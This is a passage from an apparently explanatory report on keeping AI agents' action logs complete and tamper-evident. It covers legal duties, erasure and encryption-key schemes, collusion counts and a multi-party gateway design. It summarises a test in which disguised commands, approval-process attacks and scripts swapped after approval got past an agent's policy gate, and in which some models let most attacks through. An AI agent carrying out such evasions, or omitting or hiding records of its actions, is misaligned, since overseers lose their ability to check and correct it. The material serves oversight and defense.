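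For the document agent, the firm would do better to compare the vendor's log with the records of its own file server and mail gateway. These records cover fewer steps than the researchers' ledger, but the vendor doesn't control them.

### Listing the records that should exist

An auditor comparing records can find a missing entry only if another record mentions the event. The auditor may also need to know whether the missing record should exist at all. For example, there should be a delivery record for an email that the gateway accepted, but not for one that an approver refused.

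Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, set out how to specify this in advance. The firm lists the events that make a record due, who must write it, what it must contain and when it must reach the auditor. A list for the document agent might begin like this:

| If this happens | This record is due | From |
|---|---|---|
| The file server releases a file to the agent | A tool call naming the file | The harness |
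| The gateway accepts an email from the agent | An earlier approval of the recipient and attachment | The authorization server |
| The gateway accepts an email from the agent | The delivery result, within a day | The mail gateway |
| An approver refuses an email | A refusal with a reason | The authorization server |

The auditor then reaches one of three results. The evidence is "incomplete" if a specific record is due and the auditor can establish that it hasn't arrived. It is "complete within scope" if the auditor can justify the list of due records and has all of them. Otherwise the result is "unknown". An empty search doesn't establish that a record is missing, because the search may not have covered everything the auditor holds.

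Wu and colleagues' example is a request to disable an account. Once the request goes out, seven records become due, including a final result by time 30. At time 31 the auditor has only six, so the evidence is incomplete. The last record arrives at time 40, so the evidence is complete when assessed at time 41, though the missed deadline still appears in the report. If an approver had refused the request, only four records would have been due. The refusal has to be on record, because otherwise a dishonest firm could excuse any missing result by claiming the request never went out.

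In this example, readers can also mistake a complete record of one attempt for a complete record of every attempt. All seven records for one attempt may be present whether or not there were others. Without a reliable list of attempts, the result across all of them is unknown.

The firm's list should also specify the details it will need in each entry, such as the file name or recipient. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data returned, so an investigator can't reconstruct what happened. Such an entry would meet the requirement if the list said only "a tool call".

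Wu and colleagues test their method only on constructed cases. Its results are only as good as the list, so a firm that left approvals off its list could be "complete" without any. The method also can't detect an event that nobody recorded, because there is then no record that requires a matching one. It therefore works best when one party records the event and another has to supply the matching record, as in the first two rows of the table.

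Missing runs are easier to detect when the firm knows in advance how many times an agent should run. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) listed and signed 30 planned runs of a simulated marketplace before starting any. When they withheld the final receipt for one run, their checker reported coverage as inconclusive. A researcher who hid an unflattering run would leave the same gap. The receipts used 9.9 kilobytes per run and added 0.021% to the time the model spent generating text. But one operator held all the signing roles, and the checker can't detect an extra run that nobody listed or registered.

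A firm could use the same approach for scheduled work. If the document agent sends the accounts to the auditor every month, the firm can list the twelve emails it expects each year and investigate any month without a complete set of records. It can't list unplanned emails in advance, so to find those it has to start from the gateway's log and look for matching entries in the agent's log.

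## What the law says must be kept, protected and erased

For some agents, the law specifies some of the records an auditor should expect, and the firm decides the rest. European law requires high-risk AI systems to produce logs, and US securities rules require brokers to protect certain records against untraceable changes. Neither requires a firm to keep an agent's log away from the vendor or to have it written by anything other than the agent's own software. Privacy law may also require a firm to erase personal data from a log designed to prevent erasure.

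### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes logging duties only on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use, and it doesn't mention agents. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, an agent that scores credit applications, filters résumés or decides who gets healthcare benefits would count as high-risk. The document agent probably wouldn't, since it only sends accounts to an auditor. If the same firm also used an agent to rank job applicants, the logging duties would probably apply to that agent.

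Article 12 governs how that agent is built. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, so notes an employee writes up afterwards don't count. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes the logs must serve: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor how it runs. The Act specifies what the logs must contain, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

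Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The duty applies "to the extent such logs are under their control" and lasts for a period that suits the system's purpose, but at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs that the deployer controls.

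The Act largely settles the question of separation by requiring whoever controls a log to keep it. If the log is on the vendor's servers, the vendor has to keep it, and the firm has to keep only the logs it controls. The Act doesn't require either to transfer its logs to the other. If the firm built its applicant-ranking agent on a vendor's model, it may be both the provider and the deployer, and then it has both duties.

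It is unclear whether a firm "controls" a log that it can download but not change. Downloading it is safer, because some vendors delete logs long before six months are up. OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform, for example, keeps data for only 30 days.

The Act also requires providers to tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and to give authorities access to logs under their control on a reasoned request. It doesn't mention tamper evidence. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* concedes this but argues that a log has no evidential value if somebody could have altered it undetected. That goes too far, since courts regularly admit ordinary business records that somebody could have edited. The author, who is building a tool for signing agents' logs, also suggests that any scheme with chained signatures and an outside key would satisfy the aim of Article 12. But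 a signed log could still leave out events that Article 12 requires it to record.

Article 15 comes closer to a rule against tampering. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might apply that to an intruder who edits the log, but is unlikely to apply it to the vendor's own staff. Article 73 bars a provider from altering a system after a serious incident in ways that could affect a later investigation, unless it first informs the authorities. That restriction covers the AI system and doesn't mention the log.

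None of these logging duties applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Many guides written before July, including Help Net Security's, still give the old date. A large company that breaks the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

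### The two logging standards

Engineers will probably take their detailed instructions from two technical standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content, and prEN 18229-1 links it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Companies may still comply in some other way.

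Neither standard was final as of September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had been in its last voting stage since August 28. The European standards body CEN opened prEN 18229-1 for member comments in May and plans to publish it on May 30, 2027. Companies with Annex III systems would then have about six months to adopt it before their duties begin.

ISO/IEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (2025) requires an organisation to identify what integrity and confidentiality protection its logs need. It lists checking the data for tampering among the steps that logging "can include", which in a standard means the step is optional. The draft also allows the logging software to be part of the AI system or outside it. A firm could apparently follow this version with a log that the harness writes and the vendor stores, as long as the firm had considered the risks.

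CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, is more demanding in places. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", whereas engineers who work on hash chains usually mean only that nobody has changed the entries. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. An authority couldn't verify this for the applicant-ranking agent if its log left out some of the files it had read. If a foreseeable harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

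But the reconstruction still starts from logs that the AI system generates automatically, so the draft's definition doesn't require a second writer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 itself doesn't specify any records or writers that would settle a particular claim about an agent.

### SEC Rule 17a-4(f)

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, must follow a much more specific rule. For years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required those that kept records electronically to use write-once storage. It amended Rule 17a-4(f) in 2022, and firms can now choose between two ways to comply.

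| | Write-once route | Audit-trail route |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff change a record? | No, not until its retention period ends | Yes |
| What must the system keep? | The record, in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase | Every change and deletion, its date and time, and who made it where that applies |
| How does an examiner get the original? | By reading the stored record | By re-creating it from the audit trail |

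Suppose the document agent worked for a broker-dealer, and an employee tried to remove "payroll.xlsx" from a record that the rule covers. Write-once storage would block the change. An audit-trail system would accept the edit but keep enough information to restore the file name and identify the employee. A hash chain alone wouldn't be enough for either option, because it can reveal that somebody changed an entry but can't restore the original text.

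Under both routes, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. This helps if a disk fails or an upload is cut short, but not if the harness never sent the entry.

The rule also requires a firm to have a backup or equivalent protection, and to be able to produce a record, with any audit trail, in both human-readable and usable electronic form. A senior officer or an outside third party must promise the SEC to supply the records if the firm fails to. If a cloud company stores the records, the firm can rely on that company's written promise not to obstruct examiners, provided the firm can reach its records without the company's help.

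This is as close as the rules described here come to requiring separation. It protects an examiner from a firm or a cloud company that refuses to hand over records, but not from a firm whose software wrote false ones. The rule applies only to records the SEC requires brokers to keep. An agent's email to a client would normally count as a business communication, which the firm must keep for three years. The rule doesn't list traces of an agent's tool calls, so a broker would have to work out whether a given trace fits a listed category.

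### Certified logs in US courts

A party that offers a log as evidence has to show that the log is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a party to do this with a written certification instead of a witness in court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, confirmed the copy.

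For the document agent, an engineer could hash both the stored file agent-march.json and the copy for the court, then certify that the hashes match. The firm would have to give the other side written notice and a fair chance to examine the file and the certificate.

The matching hashes prove only that the copy is faithful. If somebody edited the log in April and the engineer copied it in June, the hashes would still match. A checkpoint held by a witness since March could reveal the edit, though the rule doesn't require one. Certification under Rule 902(13) is harder, because the engineer has to vouch for the process that produced the log. That would be difficult to do honestly for SWE-agent, which left tool calls out of 19 of the 28 logs that Dai and colleagues examined with one model.

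Certifying a log doesn't guarantee that it is admissible or that its contents are true. The other side can still object that it is hearsay or irrelevant, and can argue that it is incomplete.

A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, whatever its normal retention settings. If it fails to do so and nobody can replace the lost records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. A firm that receives a complaint about the payroll email should suspend any automatic deletion that could erase related records. The rule gives firms a strong reason to keep logs, but a court can apply it only if it learns that a log once existed.

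### Drafts and voluntary standards

Technical proposals for agents go further than the law, but their standing varies and none is binding.

| Document | Standing | On tamper evidence | On a separate recorder or keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Request for comments | Asks how to achieve it | No requirement |
| AIMS | Working-group draft at the IETF | Required of anyone who implements it | No second writer required |
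| Agent Audit Trail | One person's draft, without IETF endorsement | Hash chain required, signatures optional | Recommended at higher trust levels |
| SCITT profile for agents | Individual draft, without IETF endorsement | Required | Independent custody of the evidence |
| AIUC-1 | Private certification standard | Secondary to its requirement to keep logs | No general duty to use an outside witness |

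NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. In it, the center asks how agents could keep verifiable, tamper-resistant logs of their actions, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization. The paper is a plan for a possible project, so a vendor can't claim to comply with it.

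AIMS (AI Identity Management System) has more institutional support. IDPro's *Assembly Required* says it began as a personal draft that combined existing login and identity standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since taken it up. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", but cautions that a "MUST" in such a draft binds only those who choose to implement it. The minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The document agent's log could therefore be tamper-evident and meet that minimum without showing who the agent had emailed.

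*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a full log format. Before a high-risk agent takes an action that changes anything outside itself, such as sending a message, the system must record the decision to allow it, and should then record the result in a separate entry. The agent may write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels. From the third level up, a gateway or other independent component "should" write it, which is the IETF's term for a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason.

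Sharif says an independent recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records". That may be true of the customer's gateway, but a gateway run by the vendor, though independent of the agent, still belongs to a party with a lot to lose. The draft's legal guidance also needs checking, because the August 2026 version still gives that month as the start of the AI Act's logging duty and describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

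Another individual draft submitted to the IETF makes the clearest demand for separation. Because operators can change the logs they control, it calls for evidence in independent custody that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. It builds on SCITT, an IETF design for registering signed statements in a transparency log. The aim is right for a dispute with a vendor, but independent custody alone can't reveal that an event was left out if nobody else recorded it.

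The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a basis for certifying and insuring AI agents. It requires companies to log what their agents do so that incidents can be investigated. AIUC-1 may have more practical force than an unfinished internet draft because customers and insurers can make certification a condition of doing business.

A firm that wants separation therefore has to write it into its contracts. For example, it could require the vendor to send signed checkpoints to a named witness every hour and to route the agent's tool calls through the firm's own gateway.

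### When an employee asks for erasure

Suppose an employee learns that the document agent opened the payroll file, and she asks the firm to delete her salary from the log. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure in several situations, including when an organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The firm normally has a month to respond.

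The firm can refuse an erasure request where it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. If the employee is suing over the incident, the firm can probably keep the entry until the case ends. The AI Act's six-month minimum could also justify keeping a high-risk agent's log, though Article 19 allows data-protection law to set a different period. Once those reasons no longer apply, the firm has to erase the data, and it shouldn't wait for a request, because the GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

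Write-once storage makes erasure difficult. If a firm has locked a person's salary in a bucket for seven years under the strictest retention mode, nobody at the firm can delete it in year two. A public blockchain is worse because the data never expire.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. It advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if that would conflict with data-protection principles, and said technical impossibility doesn't excuse non-compliance. Encrypted or hashed personal data generally remain subject to data-protection law. In 2018, the French regulator had suggested that organisations put only a commitment, a keyed hash or encrypted data on the chain. It considered destroying the secret needed to read or check these close to erasure, but didn't declare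 the two equivalent.

The same reasoning should apply to a locked archive, but it is less worrying for an outside witness. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that data stripped of names aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Their status depends partly on whether the holder could reasonably identify the person. A witness that has only the root hash of a hundred entries, and can't get the entries, would have little chance of doing so. The firm can't rely on that argument because it has the entries.

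Every extra copy makes erasure harder. The employee's salary may be in the vendor's log, the firm's archive, the gateway's record and a file that an auditor downloaded. The GDPR requires the firm to tell each recipient about an erasure unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so the firm needs a list of everyone it gave the log to.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Courts can also force a company to keep logs it has promised to delete. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

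OpenAI's continuing duty ended on September 26, 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

If the document agent had run on OpenAI's API that summer, the text of the payroll file could have stayed on OpenAI's servers well beyond the usual 30 days because of a lawsuit unrelated to the firm. The firm couldn't have counted on using the preserved copy as its own archive. When a vendor stores a log, a court can override the retention setting. Sending the vendor less personal data is probably the only reliable protection.

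### Erasing the contents without breaking the chain

Deleting data such as a salary from a plain hash chain breaks a link, just as tampering would. The usual solution is to store each event's contents, or payload, separately and chain only a short record with the time, the tool and the payload's hash. If the firm later deletes the payload, the record stays the same and every link still passes verification.

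However, the remaining hash can reveal the deleted payload. Suppose a payload consists of the employee's name and her monthly salary in whole euros. Someone who knows her name and guesses that she earns between €2,000 and €12,000 has only 10,001 possibilities to hash, which takes a laptop well under a second. The possibility whose hash matches the remaining one contains her salary, even though the firm deleted the payload.

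Adding a salt prevents this. A salt is a long random number that the recorder picks afresh for each event and hashes together with the payload:

h = H( salt, payload )

The recorder stores the salt with the payload and puts only h in the chain. An auditor who receives both the salt and the payload can check them against h. Once the firm deletes them, nobody can feasibly test guesses about the payload, because each guess would have to include the right random number. The firm can also no longer prove what the entry contained.

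A keyed hash works similarly but needs less storage, because it uses one secret key for many events instead of a separate salt for each. However, destroying the key makes all of those events uncheckable at once, so a keyed hash suits a firm that deletes whole months of logs better than one that has to erase a single employee's data.

*Agent Audit Trail* uses a different method, the tombstone. When a firm has to delete a record, it replaces the contents with a note giving the date and reason for deletion, and keeps the original identifier and timestamp. The next record's hash then no longer matches, so the tombstone also contains the original record's hash. Checking software accepts the break if that hash matches.

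This keeps the deletion visible, but Sharif overstates the privacy it gives. Under the draft, the tombstone should also keep any "content fingerprint", an unsalted hash of everything in the original action. Sharif treats this hash as impossible to reverse, but an outsider could test guesses against it, as with the salary. The tombstone also changes every outcome to "success", so a reader might not learn that the original action was blocked. Any signature on the original record stays in place but no longer matches the contents.

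### Erasure by destroying keys

A firm can't delete a payload from locked storage, but it can encrypt each payload before storing it and later destroy the key. The encrypted text then remains in the bucket, but nobody can read it. This lets the firm combine a retention lock with a duty to erase, provided the encryption stays secure for as long as the encrypted text exists.

The Agent Flight Recorder, which can encrypt its payloads, shows how easily this can go wrong. It avoids storing thousands of separate keys by deriving them all from one master secret. The derivation function, HKDF, turns a key and a label into a new key. The same inputs always give the same result, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the original key. Each batch of events gets a batch key, and each event gets a key derived from that:

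batch key = HKDF( master secret, batch number )

event key = HKDF( batch key, event number )

This works well for selective disclosure. Suppose the payroll file is in event 4,117, which is part of batch 42 (events 4,101 to 4,200). The firm gives an auditor the key to event 4,117. The auditor decrypts that payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the chain, but can't derive the keys to the other 99 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on cooperation. If a court orders the firm to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can read all 100 events.

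The property that makes the keys convenient also makes them hard to destroy.

| What the firm destroys | Can it still recover the key to event 4,117? | What else becomes unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| The event key | Yes, from the batch key and the event number | Nothing |
| The event key and the batch key | Yes, from the master secret and the batch number | Nothing |
| The event key, the batch key and the master secret | No | Every other event, unless the firm saved the keys it needs |

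Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting event keys isn't enough and that the firm must destroy or re-encrypt the batch's key material. Their formula implies that even this would fail if anyone still had the master secret, because they could instantly recalculate the batch key.

To erase only event 4,117 from a log with 1,000 batches, the firm would have to:

1. derive and save the keys to the other 99 events in batch 42;
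2. derive and save the keys to the other 999 batches;
3. encrypt these 1,098 keys under a new secret;
4. destroy the old master secret, the key to batch 42 and the key to event 4,117, including every backup;
5. start a new master secret for future batches.

At 32 bytes each, the saved keys would take up only about 35 kilobytes. Finding every backup of the old master secret is the difficult part. A simpler design would give each event its own random key from the start, so that the firm could erase an event by deleting its key. The keys for 100,000 events would take up 3.2 megabytes. The firm would have to limit how long backups last and keep the keys in storage that allows deletion, since a key in a locked bucket can't be deleted any more than the data can.

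Some information survives after the key is destroyed. The Flight Recorder leaves the time, the tool's name and the recorder's identity unencrypted, so the log would still show that the agent opened some file at 10:02 one morning. If only one person was using the agent at that time, that entry could identify them. The payload's hash also remains, so the payload needs a salt. For reasons like these, Bindschaedler and colleagues present key destruction as a practical mechanism and don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

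### Whoever can destroy the keys can destroy evidence

A firm that can make an employee's salary unreadable by destroying an encryption key can use the same method to hide a record of its own mistake. After the payroll incident, an administrator could destroy the key to event 4,117 and cite privacy as the reason. The retention lock would still protect the encrypted file, the hash chain would still verify, and the witness's checkpoint would still match. An auditor could prove that event 4,117 had existed, but not that it concerned payroll.xlsx.

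Google Cloud won't destroy a key that is protecting locked files, but this safeguard doesn't apply if the firm encrypted the payload itself before uploading it. Google then doesn't have the key and can't tell that the file has become unreadable.

The firm can make misuse harder by keeping the keys from the administrators of both the agent and the archive, and by requiring two people to approve the destruction of any key. It should record who approved it and why in the same hash chain, so that a witness's next checkpoint covers the decision. It also needs a way to block key destruction as soon as somebody expects a dispute, since a legal hold on the encrypted file does not protect the key.

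These controls work against an administrator acting alone, but less well if the firm's management wants to destroy the evidence. An outside party, such as an auditor or a law firm, could hold a second copy of the keys and release or destroy them only under agreed conditions. The firm then couldn't destroy the evidence or honour the employee's erasure request by itself. It would have to trust the outsider to delete the key when she was entitled to erasure, and not to read her salary before then.

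## Combining the parts: who could still cheat, and at what cost

A firm that combines these protections has to assign several roles, including an outside keeper for the encryption keys. The design below is for the document agent when a vendor hosts the harness and the firm owns the shared folder and mail account. It assumes the agent can reach both only through the firm's gateway.

### One design for the document agent

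When the model asks to open payroll.xlsx, the design works like this:

1. The harness writes an intent record with the tool, the file name and the task. It signs the record and sends it to the firm's collector, which numbers it and returns the number.
2. The harness sends the call to the gateway with that number. The gateway refuses any call without a valid one. It writes its own record of the request, then passes the request to the file server.
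3. The gateway records the file server's answer and returns it to the harness, which writes a result record under the same number.
4. The collector encrypts the contents, adds the vendor's and the gateway's records to two separate hash chains, and uploads both to write-once storage in an account that the security team owns.
5. After every 1,000 events, or every two minutes if fewer arrive, the collector signs a checkpoint of each chain and sends it to two witnesses.
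6. Each night, a program compares the two accounts in both directions, and compares the emails with the mail provider's trace.

The intent record is useful when an action is interrupted. If the harness crashes after requesting a file, the intent record has no matching result, and the gateway's record shows whether the agent got the file.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends writing a record whenever a long-running agent summarises its own history or hands work to another agent. For a summary, the record includes a hash of the full transcript and lists the identifiers that the summary kept or dropped. For a handover, it lists the permissions that the second agent received, so that a program can check that the first agent had them to give.

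No single team should hold all the keys.

| Part | Who runs it | What its keys or logins allow | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The vendor | Signing the vendor's records | Internal audit, through the nightly comparison |
| Gateway | The firm's IT team | Signing the gateway's records; using the folder and the mail account | Internal audit, through the nightly comparison |
| Collector and archive | The security team | Adding files and signing checkpoints, but not deleting files | Internal audit, which verifies the chains and the retention settings |
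| Encryption keys for contents | The privacy team, with a second copy at a law firm | Reading contents or making them unreadable | Two people approve each destruction |
| Witnesses | One company chosen by the firm, one by the vendor | Countersigning checkpoints | An outside auditor, who compares the two sets |
| Nightly comparison | Internal audit | Reading both accounts | The outside auditor, who repeats a sample each quarter |

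The vendor should choose one witness because the firm could use the log against it. It should also keep its own copy of the checkpoints, in case the firm later produces a different log.

### How many parties have to collude

The table below shows the smallest number of parties that could cheat without detection. These numbers apply if the vendor signs its exports, the parties have different owners, and an investigator compares every surviving copy and checkpoint.

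| Design | To alter an old entry | To omit a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps the only log | 1: the vendor | 1: the vendor |
| Vendor's export in the customer's ordinary bucket | 2: the vendor and the customer | 1: the vendor |
| The same export in write-once storage | 2: the vendor, and either the customer or the cloud company | 1: the vendor |
| Write-once storage and two witnesses | 4: the vendor, the customer and both witnesses | 1: the vendor |
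| The same, with a second writer at the customer's gateway | 4: the vendor, the customer and both witnesses | 2: the vendor and the customer |
| Receipts from the receiving service, with no other log | 2: the service and the operator of the public log, plus any witnesses to that log | 1: the service |

Better storage and more witnesses never raise the number in the last column, because they protect only what the vendor's harness logged. A firm mainly worried about missing entries should therefore pay for the gateway before witnesses.

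Write-once storage doesn't add another party who would have to collude either, because the customer could show an investigator a different bucket. It does protect the logs from the firm's own administrators, who are probably a more common danger than a conspiracy between two companies.

Several conditions can lower these numbers. If the vendor doesn't sign its exports and deletes its own copy after 30 days, the customer can alter an ordinary bucket without help. If Amazon runs both the agent and the archive, it counts as one party. If the harness can act without going through the gateway, the vendor can again omit an entry by itself.

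Requiring two parties to collude may also not be enough to protect an outsider. After the payroll incident, the vendor and the firm might both prefer that the employee never find out. To hide an email from her, they would need the mail provider's help for as long as the provider keeps its trace of the email. Hiding it is harder if an auditor collects that trace directly from the provider. If another company supplies the model, its copy of the agent's request also makes hiding the email harder for as long as that copy exists.

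If the firm compares receipts with the vendor's log, an omission requires both the vendor and the service.

### A test of separated roles

The number of colluding parties doesn't show whether a hijacked agent could get past the gateway. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, by Qishuai Jing, tested a similar division of roles on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't write to the gate, the gate's rules or the log.

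Each approval works only once and only for the exact bytes of the file that will run. Jing added both restrictions after attacks succeeded without them. In an early version, an attacker could get a harmless script approved, change its contents and run it. Having the executor recheck the file just before running it increased the system's block rate for attacks on approved actions from 61.3% to 90.3%.

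The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised actions that could run.

| Setup | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
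| All four roles, with the check before running | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which restricts where programs can write, accounts for the last drop and for all the refused tasks. The gate allowed actions in some folders where the sandbox forbade writing, so a firm could avoid some refusals by giving both the same list of allowed folders. Jing's first figure for refusals was 20.4%, but almost half of those refusals came from a simulation that counted reads as writes.

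The 7.7% also comes from the simulation. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that properly tested it (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had predicted that a different five would succeed, so the close match between the two rates is partly luck. One real attack deleted a file on another disk without triggering any refusal.

Jing also tried simply telling three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. The scoring is strict because Jing counts a request for approval as a successful attack, since an agent might approve its own request. The prompt had told the models to make such requests, so an instruction may work better when a person answers them. However, the gate did far better under the same scoring rule.

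For the document agent, the experiment supports putting the gateway and its rules where the agent can't change them. It supports relying on the gateway alone less strongly, because almost a third of disguised attacks got past it before Jing added the sandbox.

### When logging fails

Jing's log kept every record when actions arrived one at a time. When two programs wrote to it at once, it silently lost 9.66% of its records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. Making the programs take turns and confirming that each record had reached the disk stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The software also skipped damaged lines when it read the log, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate count.

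The gateway should number each record before sending it so that such losses are visible. The collector should be the only program that writes to the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues also use a single writer for calls that finish at the same time.

Large logs can slow the agent down if the gateway has to search them for earlier approvals. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 676 milliseconds to find the oldest record and 164 to find a recent one. Reading the file from the end cut these times to 228 milliseconds and less than 1 millisecond. A firm that logs a million events a day reaches 50,000 lines in 72 minutes, so it needs an index from the start.

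The firm also has to decide in advance when the agent should stop.

| What fails | What the agent should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's recorder | Stop | Nobody outside the vendor would be recording its actions |
| The connection to the archive | Continue for a limited time while the collector stores records on its own disk | At a million events a day, a ten-minute gap is about 7,000 events |
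| One witness | Continue, and resend the checkpoint later | The other witness still has one |
| Both witnesses | Continue with low-risk work only | The firm could change recent records unnoticed |
| The nightly comparison | Continue, and alert internal audit | The program can compare the same records the next day |

A strict rule lets attackers shut the agent down, for example by filling the collector's disk. A rule for each type of action limits the damage. While the recorder is down, the document agent could go on reading the accounts but wait for the recorder to return before sending an email. Bindschaedler and colleagues let actions continue when their blockchain is unavailable, and accept that more of the log is exposed until the connection returns.

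A setting that is supposed to stop the agent may not work. Jing's system failed safely in 87.5% of the tests with deliberate faults. At one point the measured rate fell to 81.2% because a software change had silently disabled one of the faults. A firm should check that its failure tests still cause the intended failures.

The regular checkpoint in step 5 is also a heartbeat. If it includes the number of events so far, a witness can distinguish a period without events from a collector that has stopped working. Somebody has to respond when a checkpoint is late, so the contract with each witness should name a person to call. To test whether the harness is still reporting, the firm can have the agent open a harmless file every hour and check that this appears in both accounts.

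Somebody also has to pay for verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, that whoever runs a recorder deposit money that anybody can claim by proving fraud. The deposit could reward a stranger for finding two conflicting checkpoints, but it would do little about omissions, because a stranger can't read the private records that would expose them. For most firms, an ordinary audit contract is more practical. The firm can plant a few discrepancies in a test copy and see whether the auditor finds them. Finding them is better evidence of careful work than a series of clean reports.

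### The bill for a million events a day

Suppose the firm's agents produce a million events a day, each with 20 kilobytes of contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format adds 512 bytes per event. The second writer's ledger needs 1.08 times as much space as the contents and those 512 bytes combined, based on the ratio from Dai and colleagues. In September 2026, Amazon's standard storage in Northern Virginia cost $0.023 per gigabyte per month.

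| Item | Data after one year | Monthly storage cost at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Event records | 187 GB | $4 |
| Contents | 7.3 TB | $168 |
| Second writer's ledger | 8.1 TB | $186 |
| Total | 15.6 TB | $358 |

The ledger would take up 20.8 TB and cost $479 a month if the firm stored it as wastefully as the researchers did. Either ratio could be quite different outside coding tasks.

One of Amazon's archive classes still allows immediate access and costs $0.004 per gigabyte, which would cut the total to about $62 a month. Reading everything back would then cost about $467, so the nightly comparison should run before the data moves there. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, this class bills every file as at least 128 kilobytes, so if the firm saved each 512-byte record as its own file, it would pay for about 256 times as much data as it stored. Combining 1,000 events in one file avoids this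 and cuts the standard upload fee for the records from $5 a day to half a cent.

AWS doesn't charge to move data between buckets in the same region. Keeping a second copy with another cloud company would cost about $108 a month in transfer fees, at AWS's example rate of $0.09 per gigabyte, plus storage.

If the firm published its checkpoints on a blockchain instead of sending them to witnesses, it would pay about $23 a day at 100 events per checkpoint or $2.30 a day at 1,000, based on the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues project for the cheaper network. Publishing every 100 events would cost almost $700 a month, roughly twice the storage bill. It would shorten the exposed period from about 86 seconds to 9, but few firms would need that. The price of two witnesses under contract would depend on what the firm negotiated.

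Hash-chained logging takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026), another hash-chained recorder, took 22 microseconds per event in a test. At that rate, a million events a day would take about 22 seconds.

A searchable tracing service costs more than the archive. The table shows approximate list prices for a 30-day month, assuming that half of the million events are model calls and that each agent run has 100 events.

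| Service | Monthly price | How long it keeps traces |
|---|---|---|
| Langfuse Pro | $2,220 | 3 years |
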